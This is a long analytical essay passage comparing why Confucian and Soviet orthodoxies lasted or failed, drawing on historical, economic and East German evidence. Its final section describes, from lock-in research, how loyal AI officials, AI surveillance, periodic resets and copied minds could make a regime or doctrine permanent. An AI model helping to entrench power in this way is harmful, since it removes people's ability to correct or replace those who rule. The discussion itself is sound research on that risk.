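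Each new dynasty compiled an official history of the one before. The scholars who wrote these histories judged rulers by Confucian standards and commonly blamed the fall on eunuchs, factions, and weak or wicked emperors. After the Ming fell in 1644, some writers did blame ideas. Gu Yanwu, a scholar who refused to serve the Qing, thought educated men had wasted time on empty talk about mind and human nature while the country collapsed. He called for more careful study of the Confucian classics. The Qing court blamed similar philosophical fashions and returned to Zhu Xi's teachings.

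The Qing also separated Confucian loyalty from loyalty to their own dynasty. In 1775, according to Miao and colleagues, the court published a list honouring some 1,600 men who had died fighting the Manchu conquest. A companion work shamed the officials who had deserted the Ming to serve the Qing. The court wanted its own officials to be as loyal as the men who had died resisting it.

A successful rebel had another reason to keep the doctrine: it justified his rule, since Heaven could transfer the mandate to a commoner or a foreigner. Soviet doctrine gave no one outside the Party a claim to rule. When Boris Yeltsin took power from the Party in 1991, he based his claim on having won an election.

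The protection weakened after Japan defeated China in 1895. The old explanation, that bad men had failed to follow sound teachings, became much less convincing once people could point to successful countries with different teachings. More and more educated Chinese concluded that Confucian teaching itself had made the country weak, and the next regime dropped it. In Jin's terms, the system replaced its ideology instead of restoring it.

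### Why the Soviet Party could not shift the blame for long

In its 1986 programme the CPSU called itself the "living embodiment" of the union between scientific socialism and the workers' movement, and said it had "scientifically formulated" its tasks at every stage. It also ran almost the whole economy. Fokin and colleagues point out that a Western government could blame the market for empty shelves, but the Party had abolished the market, so it had nobody else to blame.

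The Soviet party also tried to shift the blame when its material promises failed. In the 1930s it accused engineers and officials of sabotage, and later it blamed the weather or the cost of defence against the West. Most of all, it blamed former leaders. Khrushchev blamed Stalin for the terror, and Khrushchev's successors blamed his rashness for the failures of his time in office. This resembled the Chinese practice of blaming a bad emperor, and it worked at least twice, since the doctrine survived both the denunciation of Stalin in 1956 and the removal of Khrushchev in 1964.

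Blaming individual leaders became less convincing with repetition. By 1986 the Party had criticised three leaders who between them had ruled for most of the six decades since Lenin's death. If nearly every leader had gone badly wrong, people could reasonably ask what was wrong with the Party that had chosen them. Chinese writers could condemn one dynasty and praise another, such as the early Tang, that had followed the same Confucian classics. Soviet citizens had only one regime to judge by, and Lenin's few years were the only earlier period that the Party itself still described as well governed.

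Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much the explanation of a failure can matter. If *D* means that the doctrine is true and *F* is a failure, the rule is

P(*D* given *F*) = P(*F* given *D*) × P(*D*) / [P(*F* given *D*) × P(*D*) + P(*F* given not *D*) × P(not *D*)]

The numbers in the following table are invented. A Soviet citizen and a Chinese subject each begin 80% sure that the official doctrine is true. The Soviet doctrine predicted success, so failure is unlikely if the doctrine is true. The Confucian doctrine allowed for bad rulers, so failure is almost as likely if the doctrine is true as if it is false. The last column shows the same calculation for the belief that the emperor is fit to rule.

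| | Soviet doctrine | Confucian doctrine | The emperor's fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the failure | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of failure if the belief is true | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of failure if the belief is false | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Belief after the failure | 33% | 77% | 33% |

The Chinese subject is as disappointed as the Soviet citizen, but he loses faith in the emperor, not in Confucius. After a second failure of the same kind, belief in Soviet doctrine falls to 6%, while belief in Confucian doctrine is still 74%.

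Blaming a leader also helps protect belief in the Soviet doctrine. People who accept that a rash leader could ruin a sound plan might put the chance of failure under a true doctrine at 40% instead of 10%, and the first failure then lowers their belief only to 67%. Each leader the Party disowned made this excuse harder to accept, which moved the estimated chance of failure under a true doctrine back towards 10%.

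The same calculation may explain why Khrushchev took the risk. With these numbers, a success raises belief in the Soviet doctrine from 80% to 95% but in the Confucian one only to 83%, because a doctrine that can explain failure gains little from success. In 1961 the Soviet Union had just put the first man into space, and its economy had grown twice as fast as America's for a decade. If that growth had continued, promises with deadlines would have won the Party more believers than vague ones. Confucian rulers had less to gain from a good harvest and relied more on examinations and families to keep people attached to the doctrine.

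People did not revise their beliefs so neatly, and nobody measured what Soviet citizens or Qing peasants believed before and after a failure. Many also obeyed without believing, so a doctrine could lose most of its believers long before it lost its official status. The argument about blame therefore better explains why new Chinese dynasties could restore their doctrine without embarrassment than why the Soviet state fell when it did.

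## Foreign rivals and the Marxist-Leninist states that survived

Educated Chinese turned against Confucian teaching in large numbers only after Japan defeated China in 1895. Confucian China faced no visibly richer and stronger rival until the nineteenth century, while the Soviet Union had richer rivals from its founding. If such rivals bring orthodoxies down, Confucian orthodoxy may have lasted longer mainly because its rivals arrived later, and how either orthodoxy worked may have mattered little.

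### How long each doctrine faced a richer rival

Zhu Xi's commentaries had been the examination standard for 529 years when Britain defeated the Qing in the First Opium War in 1842. The examinations continued for another 63 years, slightly less than the 69-year life of the Soviet state. On this count, the two orthodoxies lasted about equally long once they faced the same kind of competition.

China had met stronger enemies before. The Song paid its northern neighbours in silver and silk, lost the north of the country in 1127, and finally fell to the Mongols. Sixth Tone describes a system that absorbed or adapted to one nomadic invader after another. These invaders were poorer than the Chinese and needed Chinese officials to tax the land they had conquered, whereas Britain had no need of Confucian scholars.

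Britain was probably richer per head than China well before 1842, but few Chinese people could have known it. From 1757 the Qing restricted European traders to Canton, and in 1793 the Qianlong emperor told a British envoy that China had no need of British goods. A rival had to be visible as well as rich, so the date when China first faced one is partly a matter of judgement.

| Official doctrine | Count starts with | Ended | Years |
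|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian examinations in China | Defeat by Britain, 1842 | 1905 | 63 |
| Confucian examinations in China | Defeat by Japan, 1895 | 1905 | 10 |
| Rule by the shoguns in Japan | Arrival of an American fleet, 1853 | 1868 | 15 |
| Tsarist autocracy in Russia | Peter the Great's tour of western Europe, 1697 | 1917 | 220 |
| Bolshevik doctrine | Seizure of power, 1917 | 1991 | 74 |
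| Bolshevik doctrine | First cultural agreement with the United States, 1958 | 1991 | 33 |

Japan shows how quickly a foreign threat can change a government's policy. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how AI could make institutions last, notes that isolated Japan had almost completely suppressed guns but took them up again after the American visit.

Tsarist Russia is a difficult case for the argument that richer rivals undermined Soviet doctrine, because it had richer rivals too. An essay in New Left Review lists its wars with Sweden, Napoleon, Britain and France, and Japan, most of them against richer countries. Russian officers saw Paris in 1814, and some led a revolt against the tsar in 1825, but the monarchy lasted another 92 years. The tsars claimed to rule by the will of God and had never promised to make Russians richer than the French. Soviet leaders had said that socialism would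 outproduce capitalism, so the goods in Western shops were evidence against their doctrine, as they had not been against the tsars'.

Confucian rulers had made no such promise either, and foreign wealth mattered to them mostly because it paid for gunboats. The court abolished the examinations to make way for modern schools, which it wanted because it kept losing wars. "Foreign competition" therefore covers two different pressures, military defeat in China and unfavourable comparison with richer countries in the Soviet Union. The similarity between 63 years and 69 may be a coincidence.

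### Caplan's argument

In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published by Econlib (2005), the American economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He calls a government totalitarian if it controls every important part of life, as Stalin's and Mao's did.

In 2018 Caplan told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that totalitarian countries are bad at inventing things and at best keep living standards where they were. Freer countries grow, he argued, which gives them better armies and lets people elsewhere compare their own living standards with those of freer countries. Caplan thinks this comparison does the most harm among the leaders of totalitarian countries. He believes the Soviet Union could have carried on, but its leaders stopped believing in it.

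Its leaders could not ignore foreign rivals. To keep up with them, a totalitarian state has to learn from them, and so must expose its future leaders to what he calls "demoralizing outside influences". This is also why he worries about any technology that would make succession easier. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it might last for thousands of years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually.

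In Econlib's *The Idea Trap*, Caplan rejects the simpler view that leaders lost faith because their policies had failed. If that were so, he argues, the Soviet Union would have ended seventy years earlier. He adds that communist living standards had never been better than when Gorbachev's reforms began. The Wilson Quarterly's *Soviet Life* (1985) supports this, reporting that consumption per head had roughly tripled since 1950.

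The same objection applies to his own theory, though, because the West was also richer seventy years earlier. He needs something that changed, most likely the trend in relative wealth. In the 1930s Soviet industry was growing while the capitalist countries were in the Depression, and in the 1950s the Soviet economy was still catching up. By the late 1970s it no longer was, and far more Soviet citizens had seen the West or met someone who had. Adding these changes repairs the theory, but a theory that depends on the size of the wealth gap, its direction and how many people can see it will fit almost any date of collapse.

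Caplan also thinks the leaders could have saved the system by killing more people. Writing for Econlib (2010), he imagines Stalin in Gorbachev's place, murdering dissidents first and eventually anyone who had ever visited the West. Nobody can test this claim, but it clarifies his argument that foreign wealth brings down a regime by making its leaders unwilling to do what would keep them in power.

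In Harrison's account, rising costs and unpunished strikes were enough without any such loss of faith. The Siberian miners who began the strikes of July 1989 complained about shortages of soap and meat, which they could notice without knowing anything about America.

### What Soviet visitors brought home

Yale Richmond, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, makes the fullest case that foreign contact mattered. In *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War*, Richmond (2013) counts more than 50,000 Soviet citizens who visited the United States under the cultural agreement between 1958 and 1988, or about 1,700 a year from a country of more than 200 million people. But they were scholars, officials, journalists and engineers, all cleared by the KGB, and so exactly the people whose faith matters in Caplan's argument.

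Oleg Kalugin, a young KGB officer, studied at Columbia University in the first exchange group and later called the exchanges "a Trojan Horse". His classmate Aleksandr Yakovlev read more than 200 books there that he could not have read at home, and in the 1980s he became the main architect of glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. But Richmond also says that Yakovlev went home still a convinced communist. The reforms came more than 25 years after his year in New York, and he spent ten of the years between as ambassador to Canada. His stay at Columbia may have planted doubts, but so may his later experiences.

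Soviet visitors could also explain away what they saw. When Americans showed the first exchange students a supermarket, the students thought somebody had set it up to impress them. Boris Yeltsin was less suspicious of the one he visited in Houston in 1989. His aide Lev Sukhanov, quoted in O'Malley's *Quote of the day*, thought "the last prop of Yeltsin's Bolshevik consciousness" probably collapsed there. But Yeltsin had already quarrelled with the Party leadership, lost his post as head of the Moscow Party in 1987, and won a seat in parliament against the Party's wishes.

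The behaviour of Soviet negotiators is better evidence than these recollections. More than 20 million people went to the 23 exhibitions the American government sent to Soviet cities, where Russian-speaking guides answered their questions. In every renegotiation of the agreement, the Soviets tried to drop the exhibitions or send them to fewer cities. They gave way in the early 1970s only because the Americans threatened to end the whole agreement. Soviet officials evidently believed that contact was harmful, though they may have been wrong about how harmful it was.

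Gorbachev fits Caplan's account less well. He said his doubts began when he was a student, a claim The New York Review of Books finds convincing. He studied in Moscow from 1950 to 1955, long before he travelled in western Europe. English (2000), in *Russia and the Idea of the West*, traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and advisers. Most writers had stressed economic decline and the cost of the arms race, according to a 2001 review of the book, America's *Russia and the Idea of the West*. These explanations overlap, because advisers learned how far the economy had fallen behind partly by studying other countries.

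Living in a richer country does not always weaken communist belief. Deng Xiaoping, Zhou Enlai and Ho Chi Minh all became communists in France around 1920, where they saw wealth alongside badly paid factory work. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and later kept North Korea closed. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan himself suggests a domestic reason for Deng's change of mind, since Red Guards had crippled his son during the Cultural Revolution. He adds that stable regimes attract cautious opportunists, who after two generations vastly outnumber the true believers. If so, the Soviet elite would have grown less committed even without a foreign country to compare with their own.

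### Evidence from East Germany

East Germany allows a more careful test because some districts had more contact with the West than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. In 1972 the government made it easier for West Germans to visit, and it simplified the procedures further for a group of districts near the border.

Stegmann (2018), in *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes*, compared districts just inside this area with districts just outside it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, any difference that appeared later came from the policy. They had voted similarly in 1946, protested similarly in 1953, and had similar shares of Party members before 1972. Stegmann found the following differences in the favoured districts:

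- West German visitors were 13.5% more numerous.
- There were 25% more days of protest in 1989.
- The former ruling party's share of the vote in March 1990 was 9.6% lower. It won 16.4% nationally, so the gap was between one and two percentage points.
- People attached less value to being dutiful and to performing well at work, the two kinds of behaviour that the regime had particularly promoted.

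He then redrew the area at random 500 times and found that the pattern would have been unlikely without the real policy. The effects on attitudes were also largest in the age groups most likely to have friends and relatives in the West.

The 25% increase in protest associated with 13.5% more visitors is surprisingly large. Simpler procedures may have changed the kind of visit as well as the number, or the true effect may have been smaller. Stegmann also measured attitudes only around 1990, when the regime was already collapsing, so his results cannot show that people in these districts had lost faith earlier.

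Television had quite different effects. West German broadcasts reached most of East Germany but not the area around Dresden or the far north-east. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used secret surveys from the period and found that people who could receive Western television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. Viewers seem to have watched it mainly for entertainment. The Monkey Cage (2011) reported a comparison of matched counties with and without reception, which found no significant difference in how the 1989 protests spread.

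All the districts in Stegmann's comparison could receive Western television, so the visits had an effect on people who had already seen the West on a screen. A cousin can answer questions and is harder to dismiss as propaganda than a broadcast. But East Germans shared a language with their richer neighbours and had a right to citizenship there, which no Soviet or Chinese citizen had in any Western country. These studies also all concern ordinary people, so they give little help with Caplan's main claim, which is about leaders. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany until October 1989, showed no sign of losing his faith in communism, and his government fell after Moscow stopped protecting it.

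### Four governments that outlasted the Soviet Union

Communist parties in China, North Korea, Vietnam, Cuba and Laos kept power after 1991. The first four differ enough that comparing them can test the explanations that fit the Soviet case.

| | China | North Korea | Vietnam | Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In power since | 1949 | 1948 | 1954 in the north, 1975 in the south | 1959 |
| Recruitment | Party of about 100 million; open examinations for government jobs | Party membership and good jobs depend heavily on the family's loyalty class | Party of more than five million; examinations for many government jobs | Party of about 700,000, chosen through workplaces and the youth league |
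| Family | Farming returned to households around 1980; strict birth limits until 2015, now encouragement to have children | Rule passes from father to son; relatives can share a prisoner's punishment | Farming returned to households in 1988; ancestor worship allowed; two-child rule dropped in 2025 | Family codes of 1975 and 2022 stress equality; many households depend on relatives abroad |
| Promises | Income per head of a "moderately developed" country by 2035 | New factories in 20 counties a year for ten years from 2024; safety from American attack | High-income status by 2045 | Free health care and schooling, subsidised food |
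| Openness to comparison | Censored internet, but mass travel and study abroad | Almost no travel; severe penalties for foreign films | Foreign social media, tourism and trade | Mobile internet since 2018; relatives in Florida |

China's Communist Party passed the Bolsheviks' 74 years in power in 2023, and North Korea's ruling party did so in 2022, but the doctrine that first justified their rule has changed a great deal in both countries. North Korea replaced Marxism-Leninism in its constitution with Juche, its own doctrine of self-reliance, in 1992. China's Party began admitting private business owners in 2002. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that China could no longer reasonably be called totalitarian, so by his definition Mao's system ended soon after Mao died.

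North Korea is a serious problem for the idea that a regime needs open recruitment to survive. Caplan describes a caste system based on the loyalty of people's parents and grandparents, which gives a clever child from a family classed as disloyal little to hope for. Yet the regime has lasted through three generations of rulers. China and Vietnam recruit much more openly, and both had long experience of Confucian examinations, which Vietnam held until 1919. Open recruitment may help a government run a modern economy even if the government could survive without it.

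The evidence on families is similarly mixed. When China and Vietnam gave farmland back to households, they restored some of what collectivisation had taken from peasant fathers, and harvests rose. The Soviet Party never made a comparable change. But Cuba and North Korea kept most farmland under state or collective control, and their parties also stayed in power.

Cuba and North Korea also weaken the argument from broken promises. Fidel Castro told Cubans that they would harvest ten million tonnes of sugar in 1970 and moved much of the workforce into the fields. They produced about 8.5 million, and he admitted the failure in public. North Korea's leaders promised a "strong and prosperous" country by 2012. In January 2021 Kim Jong Un told a Party congress that the latest five-year plan had fallen far short in almost every sector. Neither government fell. Both could blame American sanctions,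 a more believable excuse than any the Soviet leadership had in the 1980s, so a hostile rival can evidently help a doctrine as well as discredit it.

Comparison with other countries has affected each of the four differently. North Korea fits Caplan's theory well. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, put the North's income per head in 2024 at about a thirtieth of the South's, and a 2020 North Korean law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films. Even so, foreign videos clearly get into the country. Most recent refugees say they watched them before leaving, though people who leave are more likely to have watched them than people who stay.

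China and Vietnam have survived despite extensive contact with the outside world. Chinese people made more than 150 million trips across the border in 2019, and many senior officials have sent their children to Western universities. One reason may be economic growth, because a traveller from a country growing at 5% or more a year can expect it to catch up. A second is lack of interest. Stegmann cites work by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who gave students at universities in Beijing free tools for getting past the censors. Nearly half never used them, and hardly any of the others read blocked foreign news until the researchers encouraged them to. Once they did, their views of the government became more critical. The Chinese government's position therefore depends partly on how many people seek out such news, and growth gives them less reason to do so.

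Cuba has had neither isolation nor growth. Its official population fell from about 11.2 million in 2020 to under 9.8 million in 2024, mostly through emigration, which removed many of the people most likely to protest. In East Germany, by contrast, Stegmann describes how the escape of thousands of people through Hungary in the summer of 1989 encouraged public protests at home. Most of the Cubans who left were gone for good before their neighbours heard of it, whereas the East German protests began among people still waiting for permission to leave. That may explain part of the difference, but the Cuban government's willingness to punish protesters probably explains more. Its courts sent hundreds to prison after the demonstrations of July 2021.

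The Chinese army killed hundreds of protesters, possibly many more, in Beijing in June 1989. All four governments have remained willing to use force, as Caplan's theory requires. Their leaders also had the Soviet example to learn from. The essay in New Left Review argues that Russia's social collapse after 1991 strengthened Beijing's determination to resist parliamentary democracy. The life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. For a Chinese official in the 1990s, Russia may have been the most relevant foreign comparison, and it was an argument for keeping the Party in power.

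### Joining Marx to Confucius

China's leaders have also begun to claim Confucian orthodoxy as their own. In July 2021 Xi Jinping said that the Party must combine Marxism with both China's present conditions and its "fine traditional culture". Two years later state television in Hunan broadcast a series in which actors playing Marx and Confucius met and agreed with each other. Under a family education law in force since 2022, parents are to teach their children to love the Party and respect the elderly.

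*Why Marxism thrives in China* (Li, 2025), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, puts the official case. Li, a professor at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, finds four points on which Marxism agrees with existing Chinese beliefs: harmony between people and nature, government for the people's benefit, the priority of the community over the individual, and moral self-improvement. On this view, Marxism succeeded in China because people recognised it as close to what they already believed, not because anyone imposed it.

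The resemblances are real but so general that many religions and most governments would accept all four. Li does not discuss class struggle or the authority of fathers and husbands, on which the two doctrines differ most. The history is also evidence against the claim. Chen Duxiu, the Party's first leader, had made his name attacking Confucianism. Land reform destroyed the lineages' estates, and Red Guards smashed Confucius's tombstone in 1966.

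Zhao Dingxin told Sixth Tone that Confucianism and Marxism "are inherently in conflict", and gave the position of women as an example. He thinks someone could in principle combine them by constructing a Marxism that explained how social ranks work together. But he thinks this would take open competition among scholars and expert judges to reject bad work, and China has neither. Restoring Confucianism as it was would at least require replacing the present education system with the old examinations.

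Logical consistency may matter less than he suggests, since Confucians drew on Legalism under the Han and on Buddhism under the Song. But many people depended on those combinations for their living or their authority in the household, and few depend on the new one. The better reason to take the effort seriously is that it gives the Party something to offer besides growth, which has slowed from about 10% a year in the 2000s to about 5%. Promoting respect for ancestors doesn't commit the Party to achieving anything by a set date. But Chinese people can honour their ancestors without the Party, as the lineages did for decades, so even a successful revival of traditional values might do little for Marxism.

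### What so few cases can show

The best way to find the cause of a difference is to compare two cases that are alike in every other respect, but imperial China and the Soviet Union differed in almost everything, including century, technology, climate and number of nationalities. Five explanations (recruitment, force, family, promises and rivals), each either present or absent, can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Imperial China, the Soviet Union and the four surviving states can show at most six of those combinations. Many theories will therefore fit all six cases, and adding the qualification "unless the economy is growing" to rescue a theory makes it even easier to fit.

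Choosing cases by their outcome adds a further bias. Anyone who begins with an orthodoxy that lasted will find features that seem to explain its survival, and may not notice the same features in one that failed. Wang Mang, who took the throne in AD 9, was probably the most committed Confucian ever to rule China, but his dynasty lasted only 14 years. Among communist states, Albania was almost as closed as North Korea and at least as ruthless, but its Party gave up its monopoly of power in 1990. Researchers who studied only the survivors would miss this case and conclude that isolation keeps a party in power.

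The communist cases are also not independent of one another. Caplan concedes that the governments of eastern Europe fell together because Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow, so their collapse is closer to one event than to many. Comparisons within a country, such as Stegmann's or Bai and Jia's, avoid most of these problems because the districts shared a government and a period. These comparisons can show that contact or examinations changed some people's behaviour, but not how long a state would have lasted without either.

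Finally, nobody knows how long the survivors will last, and leaving them out distorts any average. In 1989 there were 15 long-established Marxist-Leninist governments, not counting those in Africa and a few contested ones in Asia. Ten gave up one-party rule by 1991, after 49 years on average. The other five had ruled for about 340 years between them by the end of 2025. If every government has the same constant chance of falling each year, the expected lifespan is

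total years of rule / number of governments that fell = (490 + 340) / 10 = 83 years

If the ten collapses count as a single event, the same formula gives 830 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the chance of falling is surely not constant and the right number of independent collapses is somewhere between one and ten. But the calculation does show that the Chinese Party's survival so far can settle very little. At 77 years, the People's Republic is still twenty years younger than the Yuan dynasty was when it fell.

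## What changes when AI replaces officials, police and successors

Every government compared so far needed people to interpret its doctrine, run its offices, punish offenders and take over when a leader died. These people could cheat, lose faith or change sides. If AI systems did the same work loyally, a regime could lose the support of most of its officials and subjects and still survive. But AI may protect a regime better than it protects the regime's doctrine. Zhu Xi's orthodoxy outlived two dynasties largely because educated men outside the government wanted it back. If a ruler no longer needed such men, there would soon be fewer of them.

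### The work that people did

| Work | Imperial China | Soviet Union | With loyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the doctrine | Scholars, examiners and the court | The Party's central apparatus | A stored AI that answers questions about it |
| Running the government | About 20,000 officials, helped by local gentry | About 750,000 holders of nomenklatura posts | AI staff |
| Enforcing the rules | Fathers, lineage elders and magistrates | KGB officers, informers and employers | AI surveillance, with robots where force is needed |
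| Replacing the leader | Usually a son of the emperor | A new leader chosen by senior colleagues | An ageless ruler, a copy, or no successor at all |

Officials, police and successors all had interests of their own. Han officials probably falsified population registers to lower their districts' taxes, and elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building in August 1991. Yuhua Wang's "sovereign's dilemma", in which a ruler with a strong central state has to fear the people who run it, comes from the same problem. AI officials would have no relatives to protect and, if their makers succeeded, no ambition to rule. A ruler could then have a strong central state without that fear.

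### How AI could keep a doctrine unchanged

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that an institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to preserve a complex set of values exactly and pursue it competently for millions of years. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It also requires most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The result would be value lock-in, meaning that the values of the powerful would be very unlikely to change. The paper says little about how likely this outcome is.

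The first step is to store the values. Writing does this poorly because a book doesn't settle questions its author never considered. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new technology, and Chinese scholars argued for two thousand years about what Confucius meant. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain, if anyone learns to make one, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders.

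Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose that each copy of a file has a 1% chance of containing a particular error, independently of the other copies. If a computer keeps three copies and accepts whatever most of them contain, the chance of a wrong result is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

where *p* is the chance of an error in one copy. With *p* at 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, and five copies reduce it to about 0.001%. The same method protects calculations. To keep the error rate constant, the extra hardware has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much duplication as one of a million. Copies in many different places would also protect the values from fires, earthquakes and local wars.

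An institution's human officials pursue safety, status and a family life as well as the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could eventually build AI systems that pursue an assigned goal more single-mindedly than people do.

Such staff might still drift. Error correction can prevent accidental changes to an AI's files, but an AI that governs has to learn new facts, and what it learns could alter its goals. The danger is real if an AI's values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, rather than kept separate. The proposed remedy is to reset the systems. For routine work, the institution would often return its staff to an earlier state. For an important or unfamiliar decision, it would start a fresh copy of the original and tell it only what it needed to know. Treating a human mind this way would be unethical, and Finnveden and colleagues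 note that some AI systems may deserve moral consideration too.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution for ever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then gives the AGI control of the police and army, or builds police and military robots that obey the AGI's rulings. The power keeps copies of the AGI in several places and from time to time restarts the original to check that the working versions have not changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

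Qing emperors tried something similar by examining candidates on Zhu Xi's commentaries, but Zhu Xi was long dead and could not correct an examiner who misunderstood him. Scholars could therefore present new ideas as a recovery of the old ones. The AI judge in MacAskill's example would make that much harder.

### Four causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have made governments unstable, without claiming the list is complete, and ask whether each would still matter with AI. AI would remove some of these dangers much more thoroughly than others.

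**Foreign intervention** ended the Aztec empire after about a century and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Foreign countries can also undermine a regime by example, as Caplan argues they did among Soviet leaders. AI alone does not remove this danger. In *AGI and Lock-in*, it disappears only because the institution dominates the world and so has no foreign rivals.

Ageing and death force every human regime to hand over power. AI systems do not age, and medicine might one day stop people from ageing too.

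New technology and new ways of living can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end if there were nothing important left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think it would matter less even before then, because a government with unlimited loyal AI workers could stay ahead of any group that a new invention helped.

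**Internal rebellion** takes two forms. In the first, people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, turn against it or stand aside. This form removed more of the emperors on Wang's list than civil and foreign wars together, and it includes the 1911 mutiny at Wuchang. Loyal AI staff would prevent it. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal. A regime would need overwhelming strength to prevent that.

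A regime with AI workers would also have less to fear from people who stopped working. Soviet miners could hurt the state by striking in 1989 because it needed their coal. If machines dug the coal, a strike would do the government little harm, and only an active attack could threaten it.

AI could also make policing cheaper. In 2022, according to Finnveden and colleagues' *AGI and Lock-in*, computing hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. Running one such machine day and night for every citizen would have cost about $88,000 per citizen each year, far more than GDP per head in most countries. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade, and a decade of similar declines would bring the annual cost down to roughly $300 to $15,000. They think a dominant government could manage with much less surveillance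 than this.

In Harrison's model of the Soviet economy, cheaper surveillance could keep the economy running even after workers stopped fearing punishment. In the earlier example with invented numbers, workers who had stopped believing in the penalty wanted a reward of at least 10, and the dictator could afford only 7. If AI cut the cost of watching them from 4 to 0.5, he could afford 10.5, which would be enough to keep them working.

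### Whether ageless rulers would last longer

Caplan thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in communist states. In his 2005 summary for Econlib, he writes that "succession is the key to longevity". His evidence is that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. A contributor to *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on Caplan's blog Bet On It, suggests that successors are milder because a ruthless ruler gets rid of anyone ruthless enough to threaten him, leaving only gentler people to replace him.

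MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have copied his mind into a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He argues that such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University, expects ageless dictators to make much less difference. He used databases of political leaders to estimate how age affects the risk of losing power. In Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), he says that authoritarian leaders stay in power for about 12 years on average, and that without ageing they would stay about four years longer. The risk of losing power is high at first, falls as the ruler eliminates his competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators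 die at home in bed, and most lose power to the people around them.

The same interview reports Caplan's view that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. That implies a risk of losing power of about a third of one per cent a year. With Sandberg's average of 16 years in power and a constant risk, a dictator has only about a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years. But Sandberg's average includes many rulers who fell almost at once, and Stalin had already survived for three decades. The average can be right for dictators in general and still be a poor guide to the few who have made themselves almost impossible to remove, and those few matter most for lock-in.

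Ageing also mattered more in the Soviet Union than in Sandberg's data. If the risk of losing power is constant, then

average time in power without ageing = average time with ageing / (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share of rulers whom ageing removes. An increase from 12 years to 16 implies that *a* is 25%. Five of the seven Soviet leaders died in office of natural causes, after an average of about ten and a half years for the group. Using five-sevenths for *a* gives an average of 37 years. Among Wang's emperors, 54% died naturally, and the average reign would slightly more than double. These figures are too high, because many emperors died young of infections that a cure for ageing would not prevent, and seven leaders are a very small sample. They do suggest that Sandberg's four years is too low for regimes in which leaders usually die in office.

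Ambitious people around an ageless ruler would also have more reason to remove him by force, because none of them could expect to inherit power. Naming an heir seems to have made Chinese emperors safer, and an ageless ruler would lose that safeguard. Loyal AI guards would protect him from a coup.

Jacob Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for elected leaders has stayed at about 55. Medicine and better methods of keeping power are two possible explanations.

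How much these changes affect a doctrine depends on who controls it. The Confucian examination syllabus did not depend on any one emperor, but a Soviet leader could have the Party's programme rewritten, so each succession put Marxism-Leninism at risk. Keeping one leader for ever would therefore have helped Marxism-Leninism more than Confucianism, but only if he never changed his mind. Stalin reversed the Party's policy on divorce and abortion within twenty years. MacAskill thinks future technology might let a believer make his own faith unshakeable, though a ruler would have to want this before he began to doubt.

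### What rulers would lose with their officials

Voluntary recruitment helped keep the Qing in power because the dynasty needed educated men and because disappointed ones could be dangerous, as the abolition of the civil service examinations in 1905 showed. A government staffed by loyal AI would not need ambitious people's work, and if it were also strong enough not to fear them, it could survive without recruiting them.

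But besides staffing the government, Chinese scholars adapted the orthodoxy, which an AI that only enforced the version it had received would not do. In the 1850s, Zeng Guofan and others also fought to defend it.

A doctrine would lose the most from the switch to AI officials after its regime was defeated. The Manchus kept the Confucian orthodoxy partly because they needed the men who had studied it. A conqueror with his own AI officials could govern without anyone trained in the old doctrine. Even if he found thousands of perfect copies of the defeated regime's AI, he would have no practical reason to switch one on. The doctrine would then be in much the same position as Marxism-Leninism in 1991.

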